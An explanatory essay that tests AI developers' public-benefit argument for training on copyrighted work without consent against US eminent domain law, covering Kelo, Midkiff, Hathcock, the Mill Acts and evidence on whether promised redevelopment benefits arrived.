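# When promised public benefits can justify AI developers using private creative work without consent

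## What is the argument from public benefit, and why compare it with eminent domain?

Generative AI systems write text, draw pictures or compose music on request. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build them by copying very large numbers of works, including novels, news articles, photographs and songs, and tuning a program until it captures the patterns in them. The companies often don't ask or pay the people who made the works. In *Training on Trial*, the copyright lawyer Barbara Bruni counted nearly a hundred active lawsuits over generative AI in the United States by the end of March 2026.

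Part of the companies' defence is purely legal: American copyright law, they say, already permits the copying. The other part appeals to the good that AI will do for everyone. This second part is the benefit argument, and in steps it goes like this:

1. AI will bring large gains to the public.
2. Developers need to train on creative work to produce those gains.
3. Asking the owners of that work for permission, or paying them, would prevent the gains or delay them.
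4. So developers may use the work without consent, without payment, or both.

The fullest official version of the argument is the Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a brief dated 1 September 2026 that government lawyers filed in support of OpenAI in its dispute with the New York Times and other owners. This was apparently the first time the government had taken a side in the training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), and the judge is free to ignore the brief. To support the first premise, the lawyers cited military uses such as intelligence analysis and drones. They also cited research, saying that an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry and that Anthropic's Claude was speeding up protein design. The research results are real. The security claim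 relies on a 2022 warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, about the danger of failing to adopt AI, but whether to adopt AI is a separate question from how its makers get their training data.

The history of AI development supports the second premise. In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, the law professor Edward Lee traces AI's recent advances to larger and more diverse collections of data. The U.S. Copyright Office made a similar link in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, writing that the technology draws on "massive troves of data", including copyrighted works. This is good evidence of how developers built the present systems, but it is harder to say whether they had another way to build them.

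Most of the dispute is over the third premise. President Trump said in mid-2025 that paying for every article and book was "not doable". *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) quotes the remark and counts about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies. Neither the remark nor the count does much to settle the dispute. The deals show that developers can license from an owner the size of News Corp, but Trump was speaking of every work, and many works belong to individuals who would be hard to find. The venture capital firm a16z, whose comments Bruni quotes, told the Copyright Office that copyright liability would "either kill or significantly hamper" the development of AI models. The Justice Department's lawyers took no position on whether licensing was feasible, and claimed only that compulsory payment would "at least hamper innovation"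 and favour foreign rivals. On that wording, the benefits would still come, but later, on a smaller scale, or to another country first.

Creators have two replies. The first, which Bruni reports, accepts public benefit as the test but disputes that unpaid use would produce it. If nobody pays writers and artists, fewer of them will make good work, and the models will end up learning from the output of other models. The second reply is that public benefit is the wrong test. *The Author Is Sovereign* (Fitas, 2025), a short manifesto, holds that nobody may use a work without the author's explicit permission, and that a government wanting general access has to negotiate payment first. Fitas asserts this more than he argues for it, and the rule would also forbid a critic to quote two lines of a poem without permission in order to attack them.

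### What developers copy, and what copyright protects

AI developers start a training set by copying large amounts of material. They use programs to fetch web pages automatically, buy and scan printed books, and license archives, and some have downloaded books from pirate sites. One collection for training image generators, LAION-5B, has more than five billion pairs of pictures and captions.

Training makes further copies. The developer converts the text into numbers that can represent the meanings of words and their relationships, and feeds these to the model. The software then removes a word from a passage, has the model predict it, compares the guess with the original, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next guess slightly better. It does this billions of times. The finished model is mostly a record of patterns, though the New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models can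 also reproduce portions of its articles. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a given work was used. In *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, Alan Shimel (2026), who runs a small publisher and acknowledges having a stake, complains that OpenAI describes its sources only in broad categories, so publishers like his own have no way to check.

Copyright protects an original work once its author has fixed it in some tangible form, such as a page or a recording. American law also requires a human author and some degree of creativity (Luckett 2026). With certain exceptions, only the copyright owner may copy the work or distribute copies to the public. Authors can sell the right, so the owner is often a publisher or a record label. Copyright covers the particular words or images but not facts or ideas, so anyone may retell the news that a reporter uncovered. Training an AI model raises a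 copyright question because it involves copying whole works, even if no reader ever sees the copies.

Fair use is the exception that matters most in the American cases. It allows some copying, typically for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research. Judges decide case by case, weighing four factors in the Copyright Act, and can consider public benefit as they do so. But the outcome is all or nothing. Fair use is not infringement, so the copier needs no permission and owes no fee. Otherwise, the owner can sue for damages and may be able to stop the copying.

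### Eminent domain and its four requirements

Eminent domain is a government's power to take private property for public use without the owner's consent, as long as it pays. The usual case is a road, which needs an unbroken strip of land. Any one owner on the route could refuse to sell or demand a very high price. Economists call such an owner a holdout, and eminent domain removes the holdout's veto. The US Constitution does not explicitly grant this power. The Fifth Amendment only forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation", but in *Kohl v. United States* (1875) the Supreme Court read that ban as implying that the government may take property if it pays.

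Premise 3 resembles the argument for eminent domain. An AI developer wants to use many owners' property for one project and says that getting everyone's consent would make the project unworkable. The comparison is imperfect, because a model can usually do without any one novel, while a road can't skip a farm in the middle of its route. American courts have considered claims of this kind for a century and a half, so their four requirements make a useful checklist.

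Eminent domain first requires lawful authority, which generally comes from a statute that may attach conditions. For example, before the federal government takes land for an interstate highway, a state must ask for it, the Secretary of Transportation must find that the state can't acquire the land in time, and the state must agree to bear part of the cost, according to Adam Vann's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Congressional Research Service, 2023). Legislatures can also give this power to companies. According to *Authority*, MTAS's guide for Tennessee local governments, the state's legislature has given it to public service corporations, but a company must first determine that the property will go to a public use and is necessary for that use.

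The Fifth Amendment's phrase "public use" now covers any public purpose. Courts apply deferential review, accepting the purpose a government gives if it is rationally conceivable. Under this standard, the U.S. Supreme Court let a city take homes for a private redevelopment in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005). But a state still may not take property for the sole benefit of a private individual, even if it pays, according to the law firm Roetzel & Andress, which cites the Ohio case *Norwood v. Horney* (2006).

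The necessity requirement in eminent domain is less strict than it sounds. *Reviving Necessity in Eminent Domain* (2010), which argues for taking the doctrine more seriously, defines it as a rule that a government may take property only when it needs the property for the public use, with the burden of proof on the government. But the Supreme Court has long left the question of necessity to legislatures. An Ohio court held in 1969 that necessity means "reasonably convenient or useful to the public", which the National Law Review's *Can I Challenge the Authority of a Condemning Party in Ohio?* cites to show how low the bar is. Owners do sometimes win. The law blog Inverse Condemnation (2022) describes, with some surprise, a Louisiana case in which the courts stopped a local government from taking land for drainage works because it wanted more than it needed.

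The last requirement, just compensation, usually means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Owners seldom recover for indirect losses, so a taking can leave them worse off even when they are paid.

| Requirement | What it asks of a government | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | A statute that grants the power | No statute grants a power to take; developers rely on fair use |
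| Public use | A conceivable public purpose | Premise 1: gains in science, security and the economy |
| Necessity (weak form) | Property that is reasonably useful for the purpose | Premises 2 and 3: the need for creative work, and the cost of asking or paying |
| Just compensation | Fair market value | No general payment; some licences and settlements |

AI training looks weakest in the first row. Congress has passed no exemption for it, and Justice Department lawyers stated in a footnote that the government does not claim that it authorised the copying or that anyone did it for the benefit of the United States. A developer would answer, correctly, that fair use is itself an act of Congress. But a legislature authorises a road before construction begins, whereas a judge rules on fair use after the developer has copied the books.

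The benefit argument would do well on public use and necessity, perhaps too well. Better medicines and a stronger defence are conceivable public purposes. Creative work is useful for training, and the weak form of necessity requires only the government's modest claim that licensing would hamper innovation, not proof that AI can't be built another way. But courts defer on these points to elected bodies, which answer to the owners as voters, and a company's forecast about its own product doesn't warrant the same deference.

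No known court decision treats a private developer's training as a taking. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment binds governments, and the plaintiffs in the AI cases are suing companies for infringement. Even Shimel, who thinks publishers are being made to finance a national project, concedes that if training is fair use, the owner had no right to exclude it and there is nothing to take. The nearest ruling is against the government. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the Copyright Office had committed an uncompensated taking when it demanded free physical copies of books from Valancourt, a small publisher, as Copyhype (2026) recounts. Lawfare reports that xAI has also invoked the clause, against a California law that would make it publish information about its training data. The comparison with eminent domain helps test the public-benefit argument by showing how people have handled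 a similar claim, but it gives no creator a case in court.

### Whether to take and whether to pay

Courts decide separately whether a government may take property and whether it must pay for it. In *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), which Oregon State University's *The Takings Clause* reprints, a Pennsylvania law had barred coal mining that would make houses sink. Justice Holmes was ready to assume that the need was pressing enough to justify eminent domain. The remaining question was who should bear the loss, and the Court refused to let the state put it on the coal company without payment. The principle is now firmer when a regulation leaves an owner with no economically viable use of land. In that case, the Congressional Research Service notes, the government owes compensation regardless of the interest it is promoting.

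Even when the benefit argument supports using works without consent, it often doesn't support using them without payment. A developer who can't trace a million authors has a reason to go ahead without asking each of them. That difficulty is a much weaker reason not to pay, since the developer could pay into a common fund or under a statutory licence (a legal right to use works without consent in return for a set fee). Some scholars would set fair use aside and go straight to such schemes. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) frames the problem as whether the original creators will share in the value they help to create.

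The Justice Department's lawyers argue against payment itself. They say that licence fees would leave the field to the few companies rich enough to pay, and that most of the money would go to old media firms with big archives. The worry about small developers is reasonable, but it counts far more against a high flat fee than against a fee in proportion to revenue. The argument would also be strange in eminent domain law, where a poor town that wants a road still has to buy the land.

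Payment also does much to make the rest of eminent domain law tolerable. Judges can be relaxed about purpose and necessity partly because an owner who loses on those points can still argue about the price. Someone who applies these relaxed tests to AI training without requiring payment is relying on a rule that no American landowner lives under, one that would allow any reasonably useful property to be taken for any conceivable public purpose at the owner's expense.

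## When may the state take property and hand it to a private company?

Eminent domain is easiest to accept when the government keeps what it takes, as with a road or a military base. AI training is closer to the harder cases, in which the property goes to a company that sells a product. Settled law bars the government from taking property for a purely private benefit, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Kelo*, but allows it to take land for a private railroad, because a railroad has a legal duty to carry everyone. Judges have argued for two centuries about the cases in between, where the new owner has no duty to serve the public but officials expect the public to gain.

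### Mills, ditches and ore

Water mills raised this question early. A miller needs a dam, and a dam can flood a neighbour's fields. Under judge-made common law, the neighbour could sue repeatedly or have the dam torn down. Massachusetts changed this in 1714, and New Hampshire copied most of its statute in 1718. These Mill Acts let a miller flood the land without the neighbour's consent and pay damages assessed by a jury. In the preamble to *An Act for the Support and Regulation of Mills* (1795), the Massachusetts legislature, called the General Court, explained that "many doubts and disputes" ought not to discourage people from building mills.

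The early acts mainly served grist mills, which ground anyone's grain at tolls fixed by law. Legislatures later extended them to factories that served only their owners and customers. In *Head v. Amoskeag Mfg. Co.* (1885), one such factory's dam in New Hampshire had flooded Head's land, and he argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the state had taken his property for a private use. The Court upheld the statute without deciding whether the use was public, a question it called "so important and far reaching" that it would leave it until a case required an answer. It treated the act as a way to settle conflicts among owners along a single stream. Each owner has a right to the stream's power, but one can't use it without flooding another, so the law lets one flood the other's land in return for payment. The Court compared this to a ship with several owners, where the majority may send the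 ship to sea over the minority's objection if it gives them security for the ship's return.

The Mill Acts look much like a statutory licence. The neighbour kept the land, lost the power to refuse, and received a sum set by outsiders. The reasoning in *Head* is harder to apply to AI training, though. Two owners on one stream physically get in each other's way, whereas a novelist who refuses a licence doesn't stop an AI developer from using anything it already owns.

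Lawyers still disagree about what the Mill Acts prove. In *Kelo*, Justice John Paul Stevens cited them as early evidence that "public use" could mean more than use by the public. Justice Clarence Thomas replied that the first mills were open to all, and that people fought hard in the state courts over the later extension to factories. The history partly supports both justices. Courts in Georgia, Vermont and Michigan struck down mill acts in the 1870s, but most states had such acts by 1885, and several state courts had upheld them expressly as eminent domain. In a 1906 opinion (reprinted by FindLaw), the Supreme Court wrote, a little carelessly, that *Head* had disposed of the objection about private use, though *Head* had left that question open.

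In the West, mining and irrigation widened the meaning of "public use". Nevada's supreme court let a mining company take land in 1876, in an opinion that Stevens quoted at length in *Kelo*. In a benefit argument of the modern kind, the judges wrote that mining employed many people, that every other industry in the state depended on it, and that one obstinate landowner shouldn't be able to block it. They also argued against the narrower test, pointing out that if "public use" simply meant that the public could come in, a legislature could take land for hotels and theatres.

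The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the wider reading, "public purpose", in an irrigation case in 1896. In 1905 it let a farmer widen a ditch across a neighbour's land, and in 1906 it let a mining company run ore buckets on an aerial line over someone else's land. Thomas objects that the Court didn't need the wider reading to decide these cases. Other landowners had a right to share the water, and the bucket line also carried ore for others, so the public, or the relevant part of it, could use the property taken.

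### Slums, landlords and pesticide data

In 1950, planners in Washington, D.C. published a plan for a poor district in the southwest of the city. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Berman v. Parker* (1954), 64.3% of the dwellings there were beyond repair, and 97.5% of the 5,012 residents were Black. A public agency would take the whole district, keep land for streets and schools, and sell or lease the rest to private developers. The owners of a department store objected that their building wasn't a slum and that the plan would take property from one businessman for the benefit of another.

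Justice William O. Douglas, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected both complaints. He said that once a legislature has declared what the public interest is, its judgment is "well-nigh conclusive" and judges have an extremely narrow role. He also had a practical reason for including a sound building. The planners believed that the district would decay again unless they redesigned it as a whole, and no such plan could survive if owner after owner could opt out.

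In *Berman*, contracts required the developers who received the land to carry out the redevelopment plan, and at least a third of the new homes had to rent for no more than $17 a room per month. A fair use ruling places no comparable obligation on an AI developer. The developer could win its case by arguing that its models will help produce new medicines, then use its computing power for advertising.

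The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hawaii Housing Authority v. Midkiff* (1984) concerned the transfer of land from one private owner to another. In the mid-1960s, Hawaii's legislature had found that 72 private landowners held 47% of the state's land, while the state and federal governments held almost 49%. Thousands of families owned their houses but had to rent the land under them. A 1967 act let tenants ask a state agency to take their landlord's title and sell it to them, and in practice the tenants provided all the money. Landlords had resisted a plain order to sell because of the tax they would owe, so the legislature chose eminent domain partly to reduce that tax.

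A federal appeals court called the act a "naked attempt" to take from A and give to B. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that a taking with compensation is valid if it is "rationally related to a conceivable public purpose". She accepted that the act might fail, but said this was not for federal courts to judge as long as the legislature could rationally have believed that it would work.

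Modern deferential review comes from *Midkiff*, which soon attracted critics. Ellen Frankel Paul, in *Public Use* (1985), wrote that the decision had "all but buried" the limit on government power. More recently, Saxer (2025), in *The Truth About Midkiff Justifies Kelo's Reversal*, objected on factual grounds, pointing out that one of the landlords, the Bishop Trust, spent its land revenue on educating Hawaiian children, and that the buyers were well-to-do. Saxer also asks why the state didn't build new housing on government land, which is a good question given that almost half of Hawaii was in government hands. Under the test that O'Connor wrote, courts did not have to consider that alternative.

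A third case is closer to AI training than either of these, because the property was information. Under a federal pesticide law, a company that wanted approval for a product had to submit research data, and the government could then use the data in considering a rival's later application if the rival paid. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which Stevens summarised in *Kelo*, the Court conceded that the rivals were the "most direct beneficiaries" but found a public purpose anyway, since Congress believed that sharing the data would remove a barrier to entering the market. Monsanto argued that the law would raise barriers instead, but the Court said the company should make that economic argument to Congress.

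An AI developer could cite *Monsanto* with some confidence to argue that taking creative work serves a public purpose. The Justice Department's lawyers make a similar argument today, that free training material helps small firms compete with big ones. But in *Monsanto*, the rival pesticide makers had to pay for the data, under a scheme Congress had enacted in advance.

### Kelo v. City of New London

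New London is a small port in Connecticut that had been losing jobs for decades. In 1996 the federal government closed a naval research centre there that had employed more than 1,500 people, and by 1998 the city's unemployment rate was nearly double the state's. That February the drug company Pfizer announced a $300 million research facility beside the Fort Trumbull neighbourhood, and local officials hoped other firms would follow. The New London Development Corporation, a private non-profit body with no elected directors, drew up a plan for 90 acres next to the Pfizer site that included a hotel, shops, about 80 homes, offices and a marina. The planners projected more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue, and the city council approved the plan in 2000.

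Most of the owners sold, but nine, with 15 properties, refused. Susette Kelo had improved her house a great deal and prized its view of the water. Wilhelmina Dery was born in hers in 1918 and had lived there ever since. Nobody alleged that any of the houses was in poor condition. The city wanted some of the land for offices and the rest for "park support", a term the city's lawyer admitted was vague and might mean parking. The development corporation was negotiating to lease land to a private developer for 99 years at $1 a year, but no one had signed an agreement by the time of the trial.

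The Connecticut courts split over how much of this a judge should examine. The trial judge blocked the takings on the "park support" parcel and allowed those for offices. The state's supreme court allowed them all. Three of its justices dissented, agreeing that the purpose was public but wanting "clear and convincing evidence" that the economic benefits would come.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. Stevens, writing for the majority, saw no principled way to separate economic development from purposes the Court had already accepted, such as mining, slum clearance and breaking up a land monopoly. He conceded that the city could not use a public purpose as a pretext for conferring a private benefit. But every Connecticut judge who had looked at the record had found no sign of that, and the city had adopted its plan before it knew who most of the private tenants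 would be.

The majority required very little evidence of future benefit. The city needed a legitimate purpose and a plan that its officials could rationally believe would serve it. Stevens noted in the city's favour that a state agency had designated New London a distressed municipality, that a state statute expressly authorised takings for economic development, and that the city had deliberated thoroughly over a comprehensive plan. He didn't say how many of these a future city would need. He wrote that a transfer outside any such plan, made simply to give property to a more productive owner, would raise suspicion, but he did not decide such a case.

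The owners had asked for a modest rule requiring a city to show a "reasonable certainty" that the benefits would arrive. Stevens rejected it for two main reasons. Judges who tested forecasts would be replacing the predictions of elected bodies with their own. And builders need to know who owns the land before they start, so making every taking wait until the plan's success was assured would stop many plans altogether. The city also did not have to prove that it needed each particular house or that it had a developer under contract. The Court repeated the projection of 1,000 jobs without examining it, and a projection of 300 would probably have led to the same result.

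Delay is a reasonable worry for a construction site but less of one for AI training, because the court rules after the copying, when it can check whether some of the promised benefits exist.

### Pretext and the fifth vote

Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote the majority needed, joined its opinion and wrote a separate one. He accepted deferential review but thought that a court facing a plausible accusation of favouritism should take it seriously and examine the record, while presuming that the government acted reasonably. In his view, the court should strike down the taking if there is a clear showing that the government meant to favour a particular private party and that the public benefits are "only incidental or pretextual".

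Kennedy then explained why New London passed. The trial judge had heard officials and company executives testify and had read their correspondence. The state had committed substantial money before most of the private beneficiaries were known, and the city had compared several plans and picked its developer from a group of applicants. The judge concluded that officials wanted to take advantage of Pfizer's presence, not do Pfizer a favour. Kennedy left open whether some narrower class of transfers might be so suspicious that courts should presume them invalid.

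These questions are useful for testing the benefit argument. New London's beneficiaries were mostly unknown, while those in the training cases are a handful of named companies, and the Justice Department has filed a brief in support of one of them. But better medicines or stronger defences would hardly be incidental benefits if they arrived, and a government can sincerely want them while also helping a company it likes. Kennedy's test is much better at detecting favours than sincere optimism.

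### The dissents

O'Connor, who had written *Midkiff*, dissented in *Kelo*, and three other justices joined her. She divided lawful takings into three groups. The government may keep the property itself, as with a hospital. It may pass the property to a private company that the public has a right to use, such as a railroad or a utility. In exceptional cases, it may pass the property to an ordinary private owner if the existing use is doing harm. Slums had harmed Washington and concentrated ownership had harmed Hawaii, so ending those uses was itself the public benefit, whereas Kelo's house harmed no one.

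Without that limit, O'Connor thought, the words "for public use" would exclude nothing, because almost any lawful use of property has some incidental public benefit and almost any property could be more productive in other hands. Nothing would prevent a state from "replacing any Motel 6 with a Ritz-Carlton". She had no faith in Kennedy's search for motives either, because the company's profit and the public's gain are inseparable in a development project, and only a stupid official would leave written evidence of a bad motive. She expected the winners to be people with political influence, "including large corporations and development firms".

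In *Kelo*, Stevens replied effectively that the Court had already allowed takings of harmless property, including the department store in *Berman* and Monsanto's trade secrets. O'Connor answered that Congress had found the store's neighbourhood harmful as a whole, but she had no answer for Monsanto and had to disown as "errant" some of her own language in *Midkiff*. The majority reads the earlier cases better, but O'Connor's warning about where they lead is hard to answer, and the same worry applies to AI training. Owners of books and pictures aren't harming anybody by declining to license them, and the whole case for using their work rests on what someone else might make from it.

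Thomas also wanted to return to the original meaning of the clause. He argued that to "use" a thing is to employ it, and that if the framers had meant any public benefit, they could have chosen "general Welfare", a broader phrase found elsewhere in the Constitution. He would allow a taking only if the government owns the property afterwards or the public has a legal right to use it. He also noted that between 1949 and 1963, 63% of the families displaced by urban renewal whose race was known were not white, and that no payment made up for what their homes had meant to them.

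Most AI companies would have trouble meeting Thomas's test. A grist mill had to serve everyone at a fixed toll, whereas a chatbot company sets its own prices and can close an account. A developer that had to offer its model to everyone on regulated terms would have a much stronger case for calling its use of other people's work public.

### Michigan's stricter rule

Michigan had gone through the same argument a generation earlier. In 1981 its supreme court allowed Detroit to take the homes of a working-class immigrant community, known as Poletown, and transfer the land to General Motors for an assembly plant. According to Timothy Sandefur, in *A gleeful obituary for Poletown Neighborhood Council v. Detroit*, many state and federal courts then took up a similar theory. (What General Motors built in Detroit, and what happened to the site in New London, is a question about results that the legal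 rulings didn't turn on.)

The Michigan Supreme Court reversed itself in *County of Wayne v. Hathcock* (2004), a year before *Kelo*. Wayne County wanted a 1,300-acre business and technology park beside Detroit's main airport. It had bought about 500 acres under a noise-reduction programme with federal money, then about 500 more from willing sellers. When 46 parcels remained, it made offers based on appraisals, and 27 more owners sold. The dispute over the last 19 parcels went to court. The Michigan Municipal League's *Legal Defense Fund Top 25* puts the holdouts' land at roughly 2% of the total. An expert forecast that the park would bring 30,000 jobs and $350 million in tax revenue.

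The judges accepted nearly everything the county said. A state statute authorised the taking, the purpose was public, and there was ample evidence that the public would benefit. The owners lost on necessity too, since they couldn't show fraud, legal error or abuse of discretion. The taking still failed, because Michigan's constitution separately requires a "public use", and the judges read that phrase as lawyers would have understood it when voters ratified the constitution in 1963. They drew on the dissent of Justice James Ryan in *Poletown Neighborhood Council v. City of Detroit*, who had gone through the older Michigan cases and identified what the lawful transfers to private owners had in common. Under *Hathcock*, such a transfer has to meet one of these tests:

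1. **Extreme necessity.** The enterprise could not exist at all without land that only a government can assemble. Railroads, canals and highways are the standard examples.
2. **Continuing accountability.** The private owner remains answerable to the public for how it uses the property, as a regulated pipeline company does.
3. **Independent public significance.** The government chose the land because of some fact about the land itself that matters to the public, such as the danger of a slum, and not because a company wanted it.

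The business park met none of them. Companies build office parks all over the country without eminent domain, the buyers would answer only to their shareholders, and the county wanted the 19 parcels only because they were inside the site. The Institute for Justice's *Landmark Eminent Domain Abuse Decision* (2004), a statement by the libertarian law firm that was already representing Kelo and her neighbours, welcomed the ruling for rejecting the idea that a company's profits count as a public use because they help the economy. The Michigan Municipal League's *Wayne County v Hathcock et al*, a brief in the case, had defended public purpose as a flexible concept that could include economic development.

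Neither the US Supreme Court in *Kelo* nor the Michigan Supreme Court in *Hathcock* examined whether the promised jobs were likely to appear. The US court held that a rational belief in the jobs was enough to justify the taking, so an owner can't contest a taking under *Kelo* by arguing that the promised benefits are exaggerated. The Michigan court assumed the project would create 30,000 jobs and ruled that jobs alone couldn't make the taking lawful, so an owner doesn't need to dispute the forecast under *Hathcock*.

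AI training would probably fail two of Michigan's tests. Developers collect books and pictures because they are useful for training, not because of any public problem with the works, and the public has little continuing control over what the companies do with the models. Developers do have an argument under the remaining test, extreme necessity, because nobody could negotiate individually with every author on the internet. But they would have to argue that useful AI couldn't exist otherwise, not just that it would be slower or more expensive to develop.

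### Why defer, and why not

The best economic defence of eminent domain is the holdout problem, in which owners of needed land refuse to sell at an ordinary price. The judges in *Hathcock* added that one holdout can encourage others, because if a railroad pays one owner fifty times the appraised value, the neighbours hear about it and refuse ordinary offers too. Thomas Merrill, a law professor who was one of the lawyers on the American Planning Association's brief for New London, has long argued that eminent domain belongs where there are few possible sellers and bargaining breaks down. He adds that judges can be less strict because taking land involves hearings, appraisals and often a trial, so it generally costs a government more than buying in an open market, which gives officials a motive to use it only when they must.

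Merrill's argument that the expense of using compulsion limits its use is clever for land, but it doesn't work for AI training, because copying a book without asking is far cheaper than licensing it. This is a reason for judges to look harder at developers' claims of necessity than they would at a city's.

Merrill's opponents doubt that holdouts are as common as cities claim. Stevens set out both sides in a footnote. The urban writer Jane Jacobs argued in a brief that private developers can assemble land by negotiating in secret, or by committing in advance to terms that leave a seller nothing to gain by waiting. Connecticut's municipalities replied that land in old, small cities like New London is so finely divided that the market can't reassemble it. Neither account quite fits Kelo and her neighbours. O'Connor noted that they weren't asking for more money and didn't oppose new development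 in the area. They objected in principle to losing their homes to other private owners. An economist may count that objection as another obstacle to a project, but a higher price wouldn't remove it. Many artists who refuse to have their work used for training also object in principle, whatever the price.

The law professors Ilya Somin and Richard Epstein, who was on the Cato Institute's brief for the owners, think that deference invites abuse. Somin argues, much as O'Connor did, that nearly every business adds something to the economy, so a standard of promised growth can justify nearly any transfer from a poorer owner to a richer one. He adds that the companies usually don't have to deliver the growth, and that the people best placed to lobby for a taking are those who expect to receive the land. Epstein has been more concerned with the profit. If land is worth far more once someone has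 combined the lots, a forced sale at the old market price gives the whole gain to the new owner. Authors make this complaint about AI companies in almost the same words.

The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, filed a brief against New London, as did Cato and the American Farm Bureau, while the National League of Cities and more than a dozen states supported the city. Defenders of deference also argue that voters can remove a council that takes people's homes, and that a legislature can change the rules. That is fair as far as it goes, but Fort Trumbull had only a few households, and so few votes.

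### Since 2005

Stevens had written that states were free to set stricter limits, and the public reaction to *Kelo* was so hostile that more than forty changed their laws. Florida banned most transfers of taken land to private owners. Michigan's voters added a ban on takings for economic development to their constitution in 2006, and that year Ohio's supreme court held in *Norwood v. Horney* that economic benefit alone isn't a public use. Somin and other critics consider many of the remaining reforms weak, because they let cities keep taking "blighted" property and define blight so loosely that an ordinary neighbourhood can qualify.

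New York was among the states that changed little, and a dispute in Utica tested how far *Kelo* reaches. Bryan Bowers and a partner planned medical offices on a site across from a new hospital. A rival group with its own medical building nearby wanted the site for parking, and a county development agency moved to take it for them. The state's courts allowed this. The owners asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule or limit *Kelo*, but in March 2025 the Court declined to hear *Bowers Development v. Oneida County Industrial Development Agency*. That refusal left *Kelo* standing but wasn't a ruling on the merits.

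The growth of AI has also led to ordinary uses of eminent domain. In 2025 the energy company PSEG went to federal court for access to private land in Maryland after landowners refused to let it survey a route for a power line. The regional grid operator wanted the line partly because of demand from data centres. A power line that serves the whole grid is the kind of private project that even O'Connor would have allowed. Taking land for a data centre itself would be much closer to taking it for New London's office park, and whether it was allowed would depend heavily on the state.

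## Did the benefits promised for such takings arrive?

The courts in *Kelo* and *Hathcock* did not test the forecasts, so the only way to check them is to look at what happened afterwards. Researchers have studied this less than one might expect. Most of the statistical work on recent takings found no gain in jobs or revenue, and the best evidence of success comes from an older federal programme that did much more than transfer land.

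### New London and Poletown

Pfizer opened its research centre beside Fort Trumbull, but eight years later it announced that it was leaving. Hoffman (2024), in *Who Bears the Cost?*, reports that the city lost 1,400 jobs and that the departure emptied its largest office complex. To attract the company, the development corporation had let it pay only a fifth of its property taxes for the first ten years, so the city had not yet collected a full tax bill when Pfizer decided to leave.

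New London spent $90 million preparing the land it took and displaced about 115 homes and 24 businesses, but the promised hotel, shops and housing were never built. In early 2023, almost two decades after the Supreme Court upheld the taking, the cleared land was still vacant. Builders began work that summer on a $30 million recreation centre covering 6.8 acres, and a developer proposed 500 apartments. Some residents would have preferred something that paid tax, which is a fair complaint because the city took the land partly to raise tax revenue.

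There were warning signs before the five years of litigation and the 2008 financial crisis, which a defender of the plan could blame for its failure. The owners' lawyers had cited testimony and a marketing study showing weak demand for new offices, and complained that the plan set no penalty if nothing was built. The owners lost the case, but their forecast proved more accurate than the city's. Hoffman adds that 80 acres of vacant land were already available without condemning any homes.

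Poletown is a harder case to judge, because General Motors did build its factory. In 1980 the company announced that it would close two plants in Detroit, putting about 6,000 jobs at risk, and offered to build a new one in the city if officials could supply a rectangle of 450 to 500 acres beside a railway line and a freeway. The city considered nine sites and found only Poletown feasible. By Hoffman's count, the project displaced about 4,200 people, 1,500 homes, 144 businesses, 16 churches and a hospital.

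General Motors had projected 6,150 jobs, but the plant employed 3,600 people at its peak. The company nearly closed it in 2019, then converted it to make electric vehicles. In December 2023 the plant had 1,180 workers. Detroit had spent more than $200 million preparing the land, and General Motors received $100 million in tax breaks. That comes to about $49,000 of public money for each job projected and $83,000 for each job at the peak.

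Even so, the plant has run for about four decades, and the 3,600 jobs were a real gain if General Motors would otherwise have left Detroit, though nobody can be sure of that. Many of the workers presumably came from plants the company was closing, so the city was paying more to keep jobs than to create them. Hoffman also blames the factory for the decline of the surrounding streets, where hundreds of businesses once traded. That is less convincing, since much of Detroit declined over the same years with no new car plant nearby.

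### Collections of failures

Hoffman describes ten other projects that went wrong, including these five:

| Place | What officials or developers planned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bunker Hill, Los Angeles (1960) | Renewal of a 136-acre district | Nearly two-thirds of the land lay vacant for 15 years |
| Mesa, Arizona (1980s) | A resort, conference centre and water park in place of 63 homes | Still vacant four decades later |
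| Las Vegas (1989) | A business tower | Vacant for eight years, until the city chose it for a courthouse |
| Cincinnati (1998) | A new site for a pharmacy, to make room for a department store | The store deal collapsed and the site became a car park |
| Atlantic Yards, Brooklyn (2003 onwards) | An arena, housing and about 7,400 permanent jobs | The arena opened in 2012; by 2023 affordable housing was nearly 40% below the forecast |

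Across all twelve projects, Hoffman counts more than 12,000 people displaced, at least 215 businesses lost and at least $643 million of public money spent. The housing total of more than 10,000 homes and apartments looks wrong, because the separate figures add up to that only if each of the 7,677 bedrooms destroyed at Bunker Hill counts as a home. Without those bedrooms, the sum is about 2,350.

Hoffman picked these projects because they failed, and accepts that many others succeed but doesn't say how many. The Institute for Justice's *Redevelopment Wrecks* lists 20 more, chosen the same way by lawyers who campaign against such takings. These collections are useful for learning how projects go wrong, but calculating a failure rate would require a full list of projects with each forecast and result, and nobody seems to have made one.

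### Jobs in New York City

The next best method is to compare every project in one place, successful or not, with a similar area nearby. Levine-Schnur and Wagner (2025) did this for New York City in *Evaluation of Kelo's Political and Economic Impact*. Their data covered all the city's takings from 1991 to 2019 and separated those for roads and schools from those for private housing and commercial ventures. For employment, they used a database that gives each business's exact location and includes one-person firms, which government figures leave out.

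The study compared parcels the city had taken for redevelopment with parcels 200 to 400 metres away that had never been part of any project, and measured how the gap between them changed once a project began. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a citywide boom. The numbers of jobs and businesses on the redeveloped parcels fell slightly relative to the others, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding parcels within 200 metres of a project or extending the tests to 800 metres made no real difference.

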